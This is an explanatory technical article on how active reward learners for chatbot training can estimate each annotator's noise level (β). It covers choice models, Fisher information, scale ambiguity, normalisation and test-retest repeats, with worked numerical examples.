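# Query designs for estimating annotator noise during active reward learning

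## Comparisons, rewards and annotator noise

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from their judgements, instead of using an objective that an engineer wrote by hand. The system learns a reward function, which assigns a number to every possible output, with higher numbers for better ones. Chatbot developers use this method in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge sample answers, the developers fit a reward function to those judgements, and they then train the chatbot towards answers that score highly.

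Most of the judgements used in reward learning are comparisons. An annotator sees two items and picks the better one, which is usually much easier than writing an ideal answer. Annotators make mistakes, and some make many more than others, so a system that learns from their answers has to make some assumption about how often they err. An active reward learner, which chooses its own questions, can also estimate this by including questions whose answers show how consistent the annotator is. Query designs for estimating annotator noise are ways of choosing those questions.

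*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical review by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives a typical comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to chatbots. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, and the annotator preferred this answer. Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, each work through hundreds of such pairs. They want the same things from a chatbot, so one reward function describes both. Ana reads closely and seldom picks the worse answer, but Ben reads fast, and his choice is close to a guess when the two answers are nearly equal in quality.

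### The choice model

Write Δ for the reward gap, the reward of answer i minus the reward of answer j. The usual model of an annotator's choice is

P(i preferred to j) = σ(βΔ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. The consistency parameter β sets how strongly the choices follow the reward gap. Many authors call it the rationality parameter or the inverse temperature; the temperature is 1/β, so a high temperature means noisy answers. At β = 0, the annotator chooses either item with equal probability. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) point out in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that an infinite β turns every answer into a hard constraint that the chosen item must have at least as high a reward as the other.

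The table gives the probability of choosing the better answer.

| | Δ = 0 | Δ = 0.5 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| β = 0.5 (Ben) | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| β = 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| β = 2 (Ana) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 | >0.99 |

With a reward gap of 1, Ana picks the better answer 88% of the time and Ben 62%. Ben reaches 88% only when the gap is 4. When the gap is zero, both pick each answer half the time, however careful they are. The same percentages recur across rows because β and Δ enter the formula only as a product. This is also why a consistent annotator can be mistaken for a large reward scale in ordinary comparison data.

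Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the logistic shape by assuming that the annotator perceives each item's reward plus a random error and picks the item with the larger total. If the errors are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a longer right tail), the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution, and the probability of choosing i is exactly σ(Δ). Multiplying the errors by 1/β changes this probability to σ(βΔ), so the temperature describes the spread of the annotator's perceptual error.

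Jeon and colleagues derive the same formula differently. They consider a person who settles for choices that fall short of the best by a fixed amount on average. They show that the distribution that otherwise assumes the least about this person's choices is the same one, with a larger shortfall giving a lower β. Normally distributed errors instead lead to the older Thurstone model, one of several alternatives that Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) list in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The logistic form is the most widely used, partly because it is convenient, but neither derivation shows that real annotators behave this way.

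### From answers to a reward function

To learn a reward function from finitely many answers, the learner needs structure that carries over from one pair to the next. The simplest is a linear reward, θ·φ, where φ is a list of an item's features, θ is a list of weights, and the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. In a language model, the features are typically the network's internal summary of the question and answer. Liu and colleagues report that this summary ranges from 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 in GPT-3. The reward gap between items i and j is Δ = θ·(φ_i − φ_j), so learning θ amounts to a logistic regression on feature differences. Choice probabilities depend only on reward differences, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change them.

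A Bayesian learner keeps a belief over θ, a probability distribution over the possible weights. After each answer it multiplies the probability of every candidate θ by the probability that this θ gives to the answer, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

p(θ | answer) ∝ P(answer | θ, β) · p(θ).

Suppose an annotator must choose between a complete but long answer and a short but partial one. The learner gives 50% probability to each of two hypotheses. Either users care only about completeness, which puts the long answer ahead by 1, or they care only about brevity, which puts it behind by 1. The probability of the completeness hypothesis rises to 88% if Ana picks the long answer, but only to 62% if Ben does. Each choice multiplies the odds of the hypothesis it supports by e^β, so it takes four matching choices from Ben to shift the odds as much as one from Ana.

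The active learner scores candidate questions by how useful their answers are likely to be, asks the annotator the best one, updates its belief, and repeats. The scoring formula is called the acquisition rule. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) choose one question at a time because finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general. With language models, asking in batches is more practical. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) describe a learner that picks a batch of pairs from a large pool, collects the labels, retrains the reward model on all the data gathered so far, and starts the next round. Learners with large reward models rarely maintain a full belief over the weights. They usually keep a single best fit, or a few separately trained networks whose disagreement is used as a measure of uncertainty.

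### Scoring a question

Two quantities do most of the work in acquisition rules.

Fisher information measures how precisely an answer pins down a parameter. Add it up over many answers, take the inverse, and the result approximates the variance of a good estimate. For one comparison, with δ = φ_i − φ_j and p = σ(βθ·δ), it is

I(θ) = β² p(1 − p) δδᵀ.

Liu and colleagues give this formula for β = 1; the factor β² appears because β multiplies θ inside the choice model. The matrix δδᵀ is built from the feature differences (with a single feature, it is the squared difference), so it makes comparisons between very different items more informative. The term p(1 − p) has the opposite effect, because it is largest when both outcomes are equally likely and zero when the outcome is certain, and a wide difference in features often makes the outcome nearly certain. Shen and colleagues compare the near-certain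 case to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. They tested eight acquisition rules on two datasets and three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and found that two classical rules based on Fisher information, applied to the reward model's last layer, performed best and most consistently.

Expected information gain measures how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty, averaged over the possible answers. Dennis Lindley proposed it as a criterion for designing experiments in 1956, as the review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) recounts. For a question q with answer y,

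EIG(q) = H(θ) − E_y[H(θ | y, q)],

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty (one bit for a fair coin, zero for a certainty), and E_y is the average over answers. In the example of the long and the short answer, Ana's choice is worth 0.47 bits on average and Ben's 0.04.

Bıyık and colleagues rewrite expected information gain as the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the annotator's uncertainty in giving it. A good question is therefore one whose answer the learner cannot predict but the annotator would give confidently. Volume removal, an earlier acquisition rule, has no term for the annotator's uncertainty. Bıyık and colleagues proved that it gives the highest possible score to a question offering the same item twice, even though the expected information gain of that question is zero. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) still uses information gain to select questions for robots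 that learn from pairwise preferences.

As Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) explain in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, Fisher information depends on the true θ, which the learner is trying to find, so in practice the learner plugs in its current estimate. When there are several weights, Fisher information is a matrix, and the learner must reduce it to one number, often the determinant. Expected information gain is always a single number and averages over the learner's whole belief about θ. It can take a great deal of computation, though less for comparisons, which have only two possible answers to average over.

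### Why β matters

The learner uses the consistency parameter twice in this loop, once when it updates on an answer and again when it scores the next question. In the example with two hypotheses about completeness and brevity, suppose the learner assumes β = 1 for everyone. An answer then moves its credence to 73%, whoever gave it. That update is too large for Ben, because it gives his mistakes too much weight, and too small for Ana.

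The effect on scoring is less obvious. Suppose the weight on one feature is still unknown, with a current estimate of 1. The learner can ask a narrow question, whose two answers differ by 1 on that feature, or a wide one, whose answers differ by 4. The Fisher information of each question depends on β as follows.

| β | Narrow question | Wide question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Ben) | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
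| 2 (Ana) | 0.42 | 0.02 |

A learner that assumes β = 1 asks both annotators the wide question. This is the right choice for Ben, but Ana's answer is almost certain in advance, so the learner gets about a twentieth of the information that the narrow question would have given.

Researchers nonetheless commonly fix β at 1, usually by leaving it out. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the canonical training loss as −log σ(reward of the chosen answer − reward of the rejected one), which treats every annotator as equally consistent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) includes a noise scale, the temperature, but sets it to 1 for simplicity. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found that earlier research also fixed β at 1 or chose it by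 rule of thumb. Their experiments showed that assuming too high a value can badly damage the learned reward.

Omitting β can be harmless with a single annotator, because the scale of the fitted rewards can absorb it. When Ana and Ben are in the same dataset, no single scale fits both. Some recent active learning methods still don't address this problem. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) presents a method for one annotator and leaves multiple annotators to future work. In its experiments with real crowd-sourced labels instead of simulated error-free ones, none of the methods compared did better than choosing questions at random. Differences between annotators are one possible reason, but this result alone cannot establish that.

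Giving each annotator a separate β is now a standard extension. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) dropped the assumption that β = 1 for everyone, but assumed each person's value was known beforehand. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) added a procedure for estimating these values. In their 2026 review, Liu and colleagues call annotator-specific parameters "a common way" to model variation between people. They also note that a single number is limited, since the same person may be reliable on some topics but not others. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) let β run from −1 to 1, so a negative value can describe a worker who systematically picks the worse item.

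The learner therefore needs a value of β for each annotator. It can estimate this by using part of its query budget for calibration questions, which it asks mainly to learn about the annotator. It can repeat a comparison the annotator has already answered and check whether the choice changes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) includes this kind of consistency over time in a proposed reliability score. The learner can also use an anchor comparison, whose right answer or reward gap it already knows. According to Shejole and colleagues, many crowdsourcing platforms already test their workers in a similar way by default. Or the learner can ask a deliberately easy comparison, with a reward gap so wide that an attentive annotator would hardly ever get it wrong, so any errors suggest carelessness.

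## What answers can and cannot reveal about noise

A learner cannot determine β from one annotator's ordinary comparisons, because the choice model σ(βθ·δ) contains β and the reward weights θ only as a product. Suppose an annotator picks a long answer over a short one 88.1% of the time. The annotator could be noisier (β = 1) with a reward gap of 2, or more careful (β = 2) with a reward gap of 1, since both give σ(2) = 0.881.

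Collecting more answers doesn't help. The likelihood of a whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its answers,

L(θ, β) = ∏ σ(±βθ·δ),

with a plus sign where the annotator chose item i and a minus sign where the choice was j. Doubling every weight in θ and halving β leaves every factor in this product unchanged, whatever the comparisons were. A thousand answers about the same pair would measure the 88.1% very precisely, and therefore the product βΔ = 2, but they would not show how to divide the 2 between β and Δ.

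For a single annotator, β is therefore a choice of unit. Setting it to 1 measures rewards relative to the annotator's own noise, so one unit is the reward gap at which this person picks the better item 73.1% of the time. Setting it to 2 would halve the estimated rewards. The ranking of items is the same for any positive β, and a negative β would reverse it.

Statisticians call the logistic model with β = 1 the Bradley–Terry model. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains the standard ways to fix its zero point, which are to make the rewards sum to zero or to give one reference item a reward of zero. Neither convention fixes the unit, since both still hold after every reward is doubled. The unit comes from assuming that β = 1.

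Other choice models have the same ambiguity. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) study a model in which the perceived quality of each answer follows a normal distribution with its own mean and spread. They prove that multiplying all the means and spreads by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged, and they add labels from outside the comparisons to recover both. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same problem for methods that infer players' payoffs from their moves. A learner that assumes twice the true temperature recovers payoffs twice their true size.

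### When the unit matters

The choice of unit starts to matter when something besides the comparisons, such as a prior, fixes the size of the rewards. In the earlier example of completeness and brevity, the learner considered only reward gaps of +1 and −1. It could not compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the reward, so it changed its credence too much or too little.

A looser prior still affects the estimate of β, but less visibly. Suppose Δ and β are both unknown, and the priors on log Δ and log β are independent normal distributions of equal width, both centred on zero. Unlimited answers from the annotator above establish only that the product of Δ and β is 2. The posterior medians of Δ and β are then both √2, or about 1.41, whatever the true values are, because the prior divides the product evenly. The posterior standard deviation of log β is 71% of its prior value, and further answers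 cannot lower it.

Costs also give the unit of reward a meaning. Suppose replacing the short answer with the long one adds a computing cost equivalent to 1.5 units of reward. The replacement is worthwhile if the gap is 2 but not if it is 1, and the same 88.1% is consistent with either gap. Chatbot developers often face a similar decision in training, where they subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves too far from its starting point. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect on the best trade-off as halving the penalty.

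### Annotators who share a reward

With several annotators, differences in β matter even if the overall unit doesn't. Comparisons can reveal these differences if the annotators share a reward function.

Let Carla be a third annotator, with β = 1. On a pair with a reward gap of 1, Ana picks the better answer 88.1% of the time and Carla 73.1%. Taking the log odds of each percentage undoes the logistic function:

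ln(0.881 / 0.119) = β_Ana Δ = 2.0 and ln(0.731 / 0.269) = β_Carla Δ = 1.0.

Dividing Ana's log odds by Carla's cancels the reward gap Δ and leaves β_Ana / β_Carla = 2. The learner doesn't need to know Δ, but the pair can't be close to a tie, because both log odds would then be near zero. Ana and Carla can also answer different questions, because a shared θ connects the pairs. The learner can fit βθ for each of them and compare the sizes of the two estimates.

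One normalisation is therefore enough for the whole group. Ben picks the better answer in this pair 62.2% of the time, which gives log odds of 0.5. If the learner sets Carla's β to 1, then Ana's is 2, Ben's is 0.5 and the gap is 1. If it sets Ben's to 1 instead, then Ana's is 4, Carla's is 2 and the gap is 0.5. Both descriptions predict the same answers to every question and imply that Ana is four times as consistent as Ben.

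The ratios lose this meaning if each annotator has a different reward function. Ana's log odds could be twice Carla's because Ana cares twice as much about the difference between the two answers. Each annotator's product β_aθ_a then needs its own normalisation, and the ratio of two β values reflects how the learner chose to normalise them. With several features, the learner can still detect some differences between reward functions. If Ana's fitted products for completeness and brevity are 1.2 and 0.8, and Ben's are 0.3 and 0.2, the two sets are proportional, as a shared reward requires. If Ben's were 0.2 and 0.3, no difference in consistency could explain the mismatch with Ana's.

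Researchers who model consumer choice call this problem the confusion of scale and taste, where scale is β and taste is the set of weights. Suppose two groups of customers have the same tastes, but one answers a survey more consistently, with a β twice as large. All of that group's fitted weights will be twice as large, and a company that looks only at the weight on price could wrongly conclude that the group is more sensitive to price. Comparing ratios of weights within each group avoids this mistake. Choice modellers have argued for decades about how much of the variation between people is due to scale. Some think scale accounts for much of what looks like variation in taste, while others warn that even models with separate terms for scale and taste may not separate the two.

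### Choosing a normalisation

A convenient way to fix the unit is to require the reward weights to add up to one. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this constraint in *The Missing Coefficients* to personalise language models. They merge a library of expert models, each trained to do well on one measure of quality, weighting each model by how much the user cares about its measure. They infer the weights from the user's comparisons, requiring each to be zero or more.

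If the weights must sum to 1, the learner can recover β by adding up the fitted products of β and each weight. For Ana, 1.2 + 0.8 gives β = 2, and dividing each product by 2 gives weights of 0.6 on completeness and 0.4 on brevity. For Ben, 0.3 + 0.2 gives β = 0.5 and the same weights. This works only if the comparisons vary enough to determine every product. Summarising radiology reports, one of the tasks that Shen, Wu and colleagues study, has 29 measures of quality, so it requires at least 29 comparisons that differ in 29 independent ways. With fewer, the estimates depend partly on the prior.

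Fixing the weights makes it important to leave β free. Shen, Wu and colleagues rescale the differences between each pair of answers so that the largest difference on any measure is 1, which keeps the reward gap from exceeding 1. If they had also fixed β at 1, every predicted choice probability would have fallen between 27% and 73%. They instead give the temperature a wide prior with a median of 2, which corresponds to β = 0.5. However, the rescaling erases the difference between a pair of answers that are slightly apart and a pair that are far apart in the same direction, so the estimated β has to average over easy and hard questions.

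The sum-to-one rule also assumes that everyone has the same total concern to distribute. A user who cares little about any of the measures and a user who cares a lot but answers carelessly would both get a low β. This does no harm in model merging, which needs only the proportions, but it would matter for a learner that used β to decide whom to ask.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, fix the scale with a different constraint, setting β to 1 for every annotator group in one topic category. Their model gives each annotator a separate β for each topic. To test it, they built 42,306 comparisons from the scores in PRISM and sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topic categories, which gave them 308 values of β to estimate. They fit these together with θ before running an algorithm that selects questions and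 annotators.

All 14 groups share θ in this model, so fixing a single value of β would have been enough. Fixing 14 adds the assumption that every group is equally consistent in the reference category, which may be false. Suppose Ana's β is 2 and Ben's is 0.5 on all topics, both answer equally many questions, and every reward gap is 1. In the reference category, they pick the better answer 75% of the time on average, so the fit gives both log odds of about 1.1. The estimated β on all other topics is then about 1.8 for Ana and 0.45 for Ben, which preserves the correct ratio of 4. But Ana appears less consistent in the reference category than elsewhere, and Ben appears more consistent there, so a learner choosing whom to ask about that category would have no reason to prefer Ana.

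Choosing one group and one topic as the reference would avoid this assumption, but the unit would be noisier if that group answered few questions on that topic. Liu and colleagues note that errors in the estimated β can change the algorithm's choice when two candidates have similar scores, and that more calibration data may then be needed.

Some models fix the unit more loosely. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which collected clinicians' judgements on mental healthcare decisions, gives each annotator an offset and a slope that acts like β. The scores of the possible answers to each question must sum to zero, which fixes the zero point but not the unit. A penalty on the annotator parameters and limits on their range keep the slopes from drifting to extremes. The final scores leave out the slopes, which serve only to refine the estimates.

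### When consistency varies from pair to pair

All these normalisations assume that an annotator's β stays the same across many comparisons. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) drops this assumption. An annotator may easily notice some differences, such as length or fluency, and easily miss others, such as a subtle factual error. An annotator's choices between two answers can therefore split almost evenly either because the answers are about equally good or because a large difference between them is hard to see. The usual model treats both cases as a small reward gap.

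If β can take a different value for each pair, no normalisation solves the problem. Xing proves that any reward function that ranks every compared pair as the majority does can then fit the choice probabilities perfectly. If annotators may also have a default preference for one of the items in each pair, any reward function at all can fit the probabilities.

Fitting a single β to such data can even produce the wrong ranking. In an example from the same paper, items A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. People pick A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%, because the difference between B and C is much easier to notice. Most people pick the higher-reward item in every pair, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards put B above A because B's 88% win over C counts for more than A's two 60% wins.

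Data of this kind can at least provide evidence against a single β. With one β, the log odds of A over C should equal those of A over B plus those of B over C. In the example, they would be 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4, so A would beat C 92% of the time instead of 60%. Xing looked for such violations in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a platform where people compare answers from two language models. The violations accounted for 4.2% of the weighted variation in the log odds, compared with 2.5% expected by chance.

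The misfit is clear evidence against a single reward scale for the pooled votes, but it is small, at 0.0034 bits per vote. It could also have other causes, because the votes combine different people and prompts. Passing the test would not show that the votes reflect only the true reward, because a uniform preference for concise answers, for instance, also adds up along chains of comparisons.

### How much one answer reveals about β

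If the reward gap is already known, the learner can estimate β from the answers. Some gaps are much more useful for this than others, and Fisher information measures how useful each gap is.

Write x = βΔ and p = σ(x), the probability of a correct answer. A correct answer contributes ln p to the log-likelihood and a wrong one contributes ln(1 − p). Their derivatives with respect to x are 1 − p and −p. Fisher information is the average of the squared derivative, which is

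p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

This is the information about x. To convert it into information about log β, multiply by the square of the rate at which x changes with log β. Since x = βΔ, this rate is x itself, so

I(log β) = x² p(1 − p).

Xing gives the equivalent result for β, Δ²p(1 − p), as one entry of a larger matrix that covers both unknowns. Using log β is more convenient because it measures proportional error and makes the result depend only on x, not on the unit of reward.

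The table compares this with the information about θ when β = 1 and the two items differ by a fixed amount of 1 on a single feature. In that case, the information about θ is p(1 − p).

| x = βΔ | Correct answers | Information about log β | Information about θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 0.08 |
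| 4 | 98% | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 | 0.002 |

At a tie, β has no effect on the answer, so the learner gets no information about it. At x = 6, almost anyone with a similar β would answer correctly, and a rare mistake may be due to a lapse of attention. The best questions for measuring β lie between these extremes. Setting the derivative of x²p(1 − p) to zero gives x·tanh(x/2) = 2, so x ≈ 2.4, where the annotator is right about 92% of the time. The information about θ is instead highest at a tie.

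The comparison depends on holding the feature difference constant. If there is only one feature and the learner can make the difference as wide as it likes, the information about log θ follows the same curve as the information about log β, because only the product of θ and β affects the answer. That is why the wide question in the earlier example was best for Ben. With several features, the best questions for estimating θ and for estimating β differ more clearly.

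Suppose the true weights are 0.6 on completeness and 0.4 on brevity, with β = 1. In a trade-off question, one answer leads by 2 on completeness and trails by 3 on brevity, so the reward gap is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. In a one-sided question, one answer leads by 2 on completeness and by 3 on brevity, so the gap is 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.4.

| | Reward gap | Information about the weight on completeness | Information about log β |
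|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off question | 0 | 6.25 | 0 |
| One-sided question | 2.4 | 0.08 | 0.44 |

The features differ by the same amounts in both questions, but the trade-off question is useful only for learning what the annotator wants, and the one-sided question mainly for learning how consistent they are. If the weights are positive and sum to one, the reward gap in the one-sided question must lie between 2 and 3, so the learner knows it fairly well before learning the weights. An active learner that always picks the best question for learning θ will tend to ask trade-off questions, and can finish with a good estimate of the weights but a poor estimate of β.

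The same mathematics applies to drug trials, with the dose in place of the reward gap and the steepness of the patients' response in place of β. *Logistic regression in three-point designs* (Vågerö and Sundberg, 2004) considers a trial with one dose at which half the patients respond and two others equally far above and below it. The steepness is easiest to measure when 8.3% of patients respond to the lowest dose and 91.7% to the highest (log odds of −2.4 and 2.4). Doses close to the middle one are best for locating the dose at which half the patients respond. A standard compromise between the two aims uses response rates of 13.6% and 86.4%.

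Vågerö and Sundberg also warn about samples with no errors. If every patient responds to the highest dose and none to the lowest, the best-fitting steepness is infinite. With response rates of 10% and 90%, this happens in 12% of trials with ten patients per dose and in 1.5% of trials with twenty. Likewise, the maximum-likelihood estimate of β is infinite for an annotator who answers every calibration question correctly. The learner can conclude only that β is probably above some value.

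The best gap for measuring β depends on β itself, just as the best question about θ depends on θ. *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models* (Khuri, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2006) reviews this problem for logistic models in general.

For Ana, x = 2.4 requires a reward gap of 1.2, and for Ben it requires a gap of 4.8. If the learner gives Ben the question meant for Ana, it gets 0.08 units of information about log β instead of 0.44. If it gives Ana the question meant for Ben, it gets only 0.006, because she is almost certain to answer correctly. A question with a gap of 2.4 is a reasonable first choice for either of them, with 0.19 units for Ana and 0.26 for Ben.

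## Asking the same comparison again

Repeating a comparison can show how consistent an annotator is, even when the right answer and the reward gap are unknown. If Ana picks the same answer both times and Ben switches, that is some evidence that Ben is noisier, whichever answer is better. Researchers call this a test-retest check.

Let p be the probability that an annotator picks the better answer in a particular pair. If the noise is independent on the two occasions, the annotator picks the better answer twice with probability p² and the worse answer twice with probability (1 − p)². The probability that the two choices agree is therefore

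a = p² + (1 − p)².

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2,

and the choice model turns this into βΔ = ln(p / (1 − p)). The equation has a second solution, 1 − p, because someone who picks the worse answer 80% of the time agrees with themselves as often as someone who picks the better one 80% of the time. The learner has to assume that β is positive.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two chatbot answers to one of their own past queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them returned three days later and judged the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. This gives 2p − 1 = √(2 × 0.68 − 1) = 0.6, so p = 0.8 and βΔ = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

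The estimate is rough. Even if all 75 repeats were independent, the 95% interval for agreement would run from about 57% to 79%, which allows any βΔ between 0.8 and 2.0. Participants could answer "about the same", and switching from a preference to a tie counted as a disagreement, so a forced choice would probably have produced somewhat higher agreement.

### Easy and hard pairs together

The calculation also assumes that all 75 pairs were equally hard, which they probably weren't. When participants had first called an answer "much better", they preferred it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". These rates give βΔ = 1.70 and βΔ = 0.88, respectively.

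Very different mixtures of pairs can produce the same 68% agreement.

| Mixture of pairs | Average p | Average βΔ |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs have βΔ = 1.39 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Half are ties, half have βΔ = 2.5 | 0.71 | 1.25 |
| 30% have βΔ = 6, 70% have βΔ = 0.62 | 0.75 | 2.23 |

The formula overstates the average p whenever pairs differ in difficulty, because agreement depends on the square of 2p − 1, and squaring gives extra weight to the easy pairs. It can either overstate or understate the average βΔ. The average p lies between the agreement rate and the formula's estimate, so here it is between 68% and 80%.

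These bounds matter when researchers use test-retest agreement to judge a reward model. The model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of the "much better" choices, which the paper describes as approaching the test-retest figure of 73.9%. But test-retest agreement compares two noisy answers, while a model's prediction is compared with only one. A model that predicted everyone's true preferences perfectly would match between 73.9% and 84.6% of their choices, so the paper's model may have much more room to improve than the comparison suggests.

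### Designing the repeats

The learner first has to choose which pairs to repeat. As before, ties and very wide gaps reveal little about β. Applying the earlier Fisher information calculation to agreement instead of correctness gives a best value of βΔ ≈ 2.75, where an annotator makes the same choice on 89% of repeats. An active learner's recent questions are often poor candidates because many are close to a tie.

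If the learner can't predict the gaps, it can repeat pairs that cover a range of difficulty. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues did this in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of 404 people who chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. In the two easiest pairs, seven of the eight listed features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two hardest, four features favoured each patient.

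A long delay between repeats gives people time to forget their first answer, but it also gives their preferences time to change. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight annotators rated how similar pairs of chatbot answers were, and each saw three pairs again after at least 12 other items. Participants in Keswani and colleagues' study answered over three to five sessions, up to three days apart.

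The repeats should also be hard to recognise. Keswani and colleagues randomised the patients' left-right positions and the order of their features each time. A learner can't reshuffle the contents of a chatbot's answer, but it can swap the two answers, as Qiu and colleagues did with every repeat, and scatter the repeats among new questions.

### What people do when asked again

The kidney studies provide some of the most detailed evidence on repeated choices. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier version with up to ten sessions over two weeks. They analysed 52 people in their larger experiment. On three pairs where nearly everyone preferred the same patient, participants made their own usual choice more than 99% of the time on average. On three controversial pairs, this fell to 86–88%. In the 2025 study, people departed from their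 usual choice 6–20% of the time, and more often on harder pairs.

These stability figures measure how often a person gives their usual answer, which is different from how often two of their answers agree. Someone who makes their usual choice 86% of the time will agree with themselves on only 76% of repeats. The 68% agreement in the chatbot study corresponds to a stability of 80% if all pairs are equally hard. Stability also makes inconsistent people look more consistent than they are, because one answer usually comes out ahead by luck. A person guessing at random would average about 59% stability over twenty presentations and 66% over six.

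Boerstler and colleagues estimated the reward gap for each person and pair from that person's answers. On the controversial pairs, answers were more stable when the gap was larger, as the choice model predicts. Haste didn't explain why people changed their answers. They took longer when they departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds versus 9.1 on one pair), and leaving out the quick answers did not raise average stability.

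Keswani and colleagues argue that such changes are not just random noise, since they are related to how hard people found a pair, how many features they used and how long they deliberated. The relation with difficulty is weak evidence for this, because the ordinary noise model σ(βΔ) also predicts more changes on hard pairs. Some people may still have changed their preferences between sessions.

Repeats are rarer in data collected for training chatbots. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues searched PRISM for near-identical exchanges that the same person had rated more than once. They found 683 such pairs of ratings, and in 20% the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

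### Comparing annotators

Repeating a comparison measures only the product βΔ, as ordinary comparisons do. But if two annotators share a reward function, having both repeat the same pair gives the ratio of their β values. For example, on a pair with a reward gap of 1, Ana agrees with herself 79% of the time and Ben agrees with himself 53% of the time. The formula gives βΔ = 2 for Ana and βΔ = 0.5 for Ben, so Ana's β is four times Ben's.

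This calculation has to be done separately for each pair, or with a model that gives each pair its own gap. Suppose half the repeated pairs have a gap of 0.5 and the other half a gap of 4. Pooling all the repeats gives 2.08 for Ana and 1.22 for Ben, a ratio of only 1.7. The pairs with wide gaps hide most of the difference between the annotators, because both usually give the same answer again on those pairs.

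Agreement is also a weak signal for very noisy annotators. Ben's 53% agreement rate is so close to a random guesser's 50% that the expected difference would reach two standard errors only after about 1,100 repeats. If Ana's answers have already shown which item is better, the learner can instead check how often Ben picks it. He does so 62% of the time, and the expected difference from 50% would reach two standard errors after about 70 answers.

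### What a repeat teaches about the reward

A repeat also provides information about the reward. If the noise is independent, repeating a pair is as informative about θ as asking about a new pair with the same feature differences, because the Fisher information of a comparison depends on those differences and not on whether the annotator has seen the pair before.

When the learner repeats a comparison, it gives up a question about something else. If two answers differ only in completeness, asking about them ten times won't show how much the annotator values brevity. A learner with many unknown weights would usually learn more from a new pair with different features.

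Repeating a comparison gives the learner an estimate of noise that doesn't depend on having the right features. Suppose Carla dislikes bulleted lists, but the reward model has no feature for formatting. Some of her choices will look like errors, and the model will fit too low a β. When she sees the same pair again, her dislike of lists affects both answers in the same way. If she agrees with herself on 95% of repeats, a correct model that knew her weights would predict between 95% and 97% of her answers. If the best fit predicts only 75%, most of the shortfall must come from the reward model, not Carla's noise.

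### When agreement misleads

Memory makes annotators look too consistent. Suppose Ana normally picks the better answer in a pair 80% of the time, but on a quarter of the repeats she remembers her first choice and copies it. Her agreement rises from 68% to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.68 = 76%, and the estimate of βΔ rises from 1.39 to 1.82. The copied answers give no new information about the reward, but a learner that assumes independent noise will count them as new evidence. Comparing agreement after short and long delays can help detect this, although a fall in agreement over time could also mean that preferences have changed.

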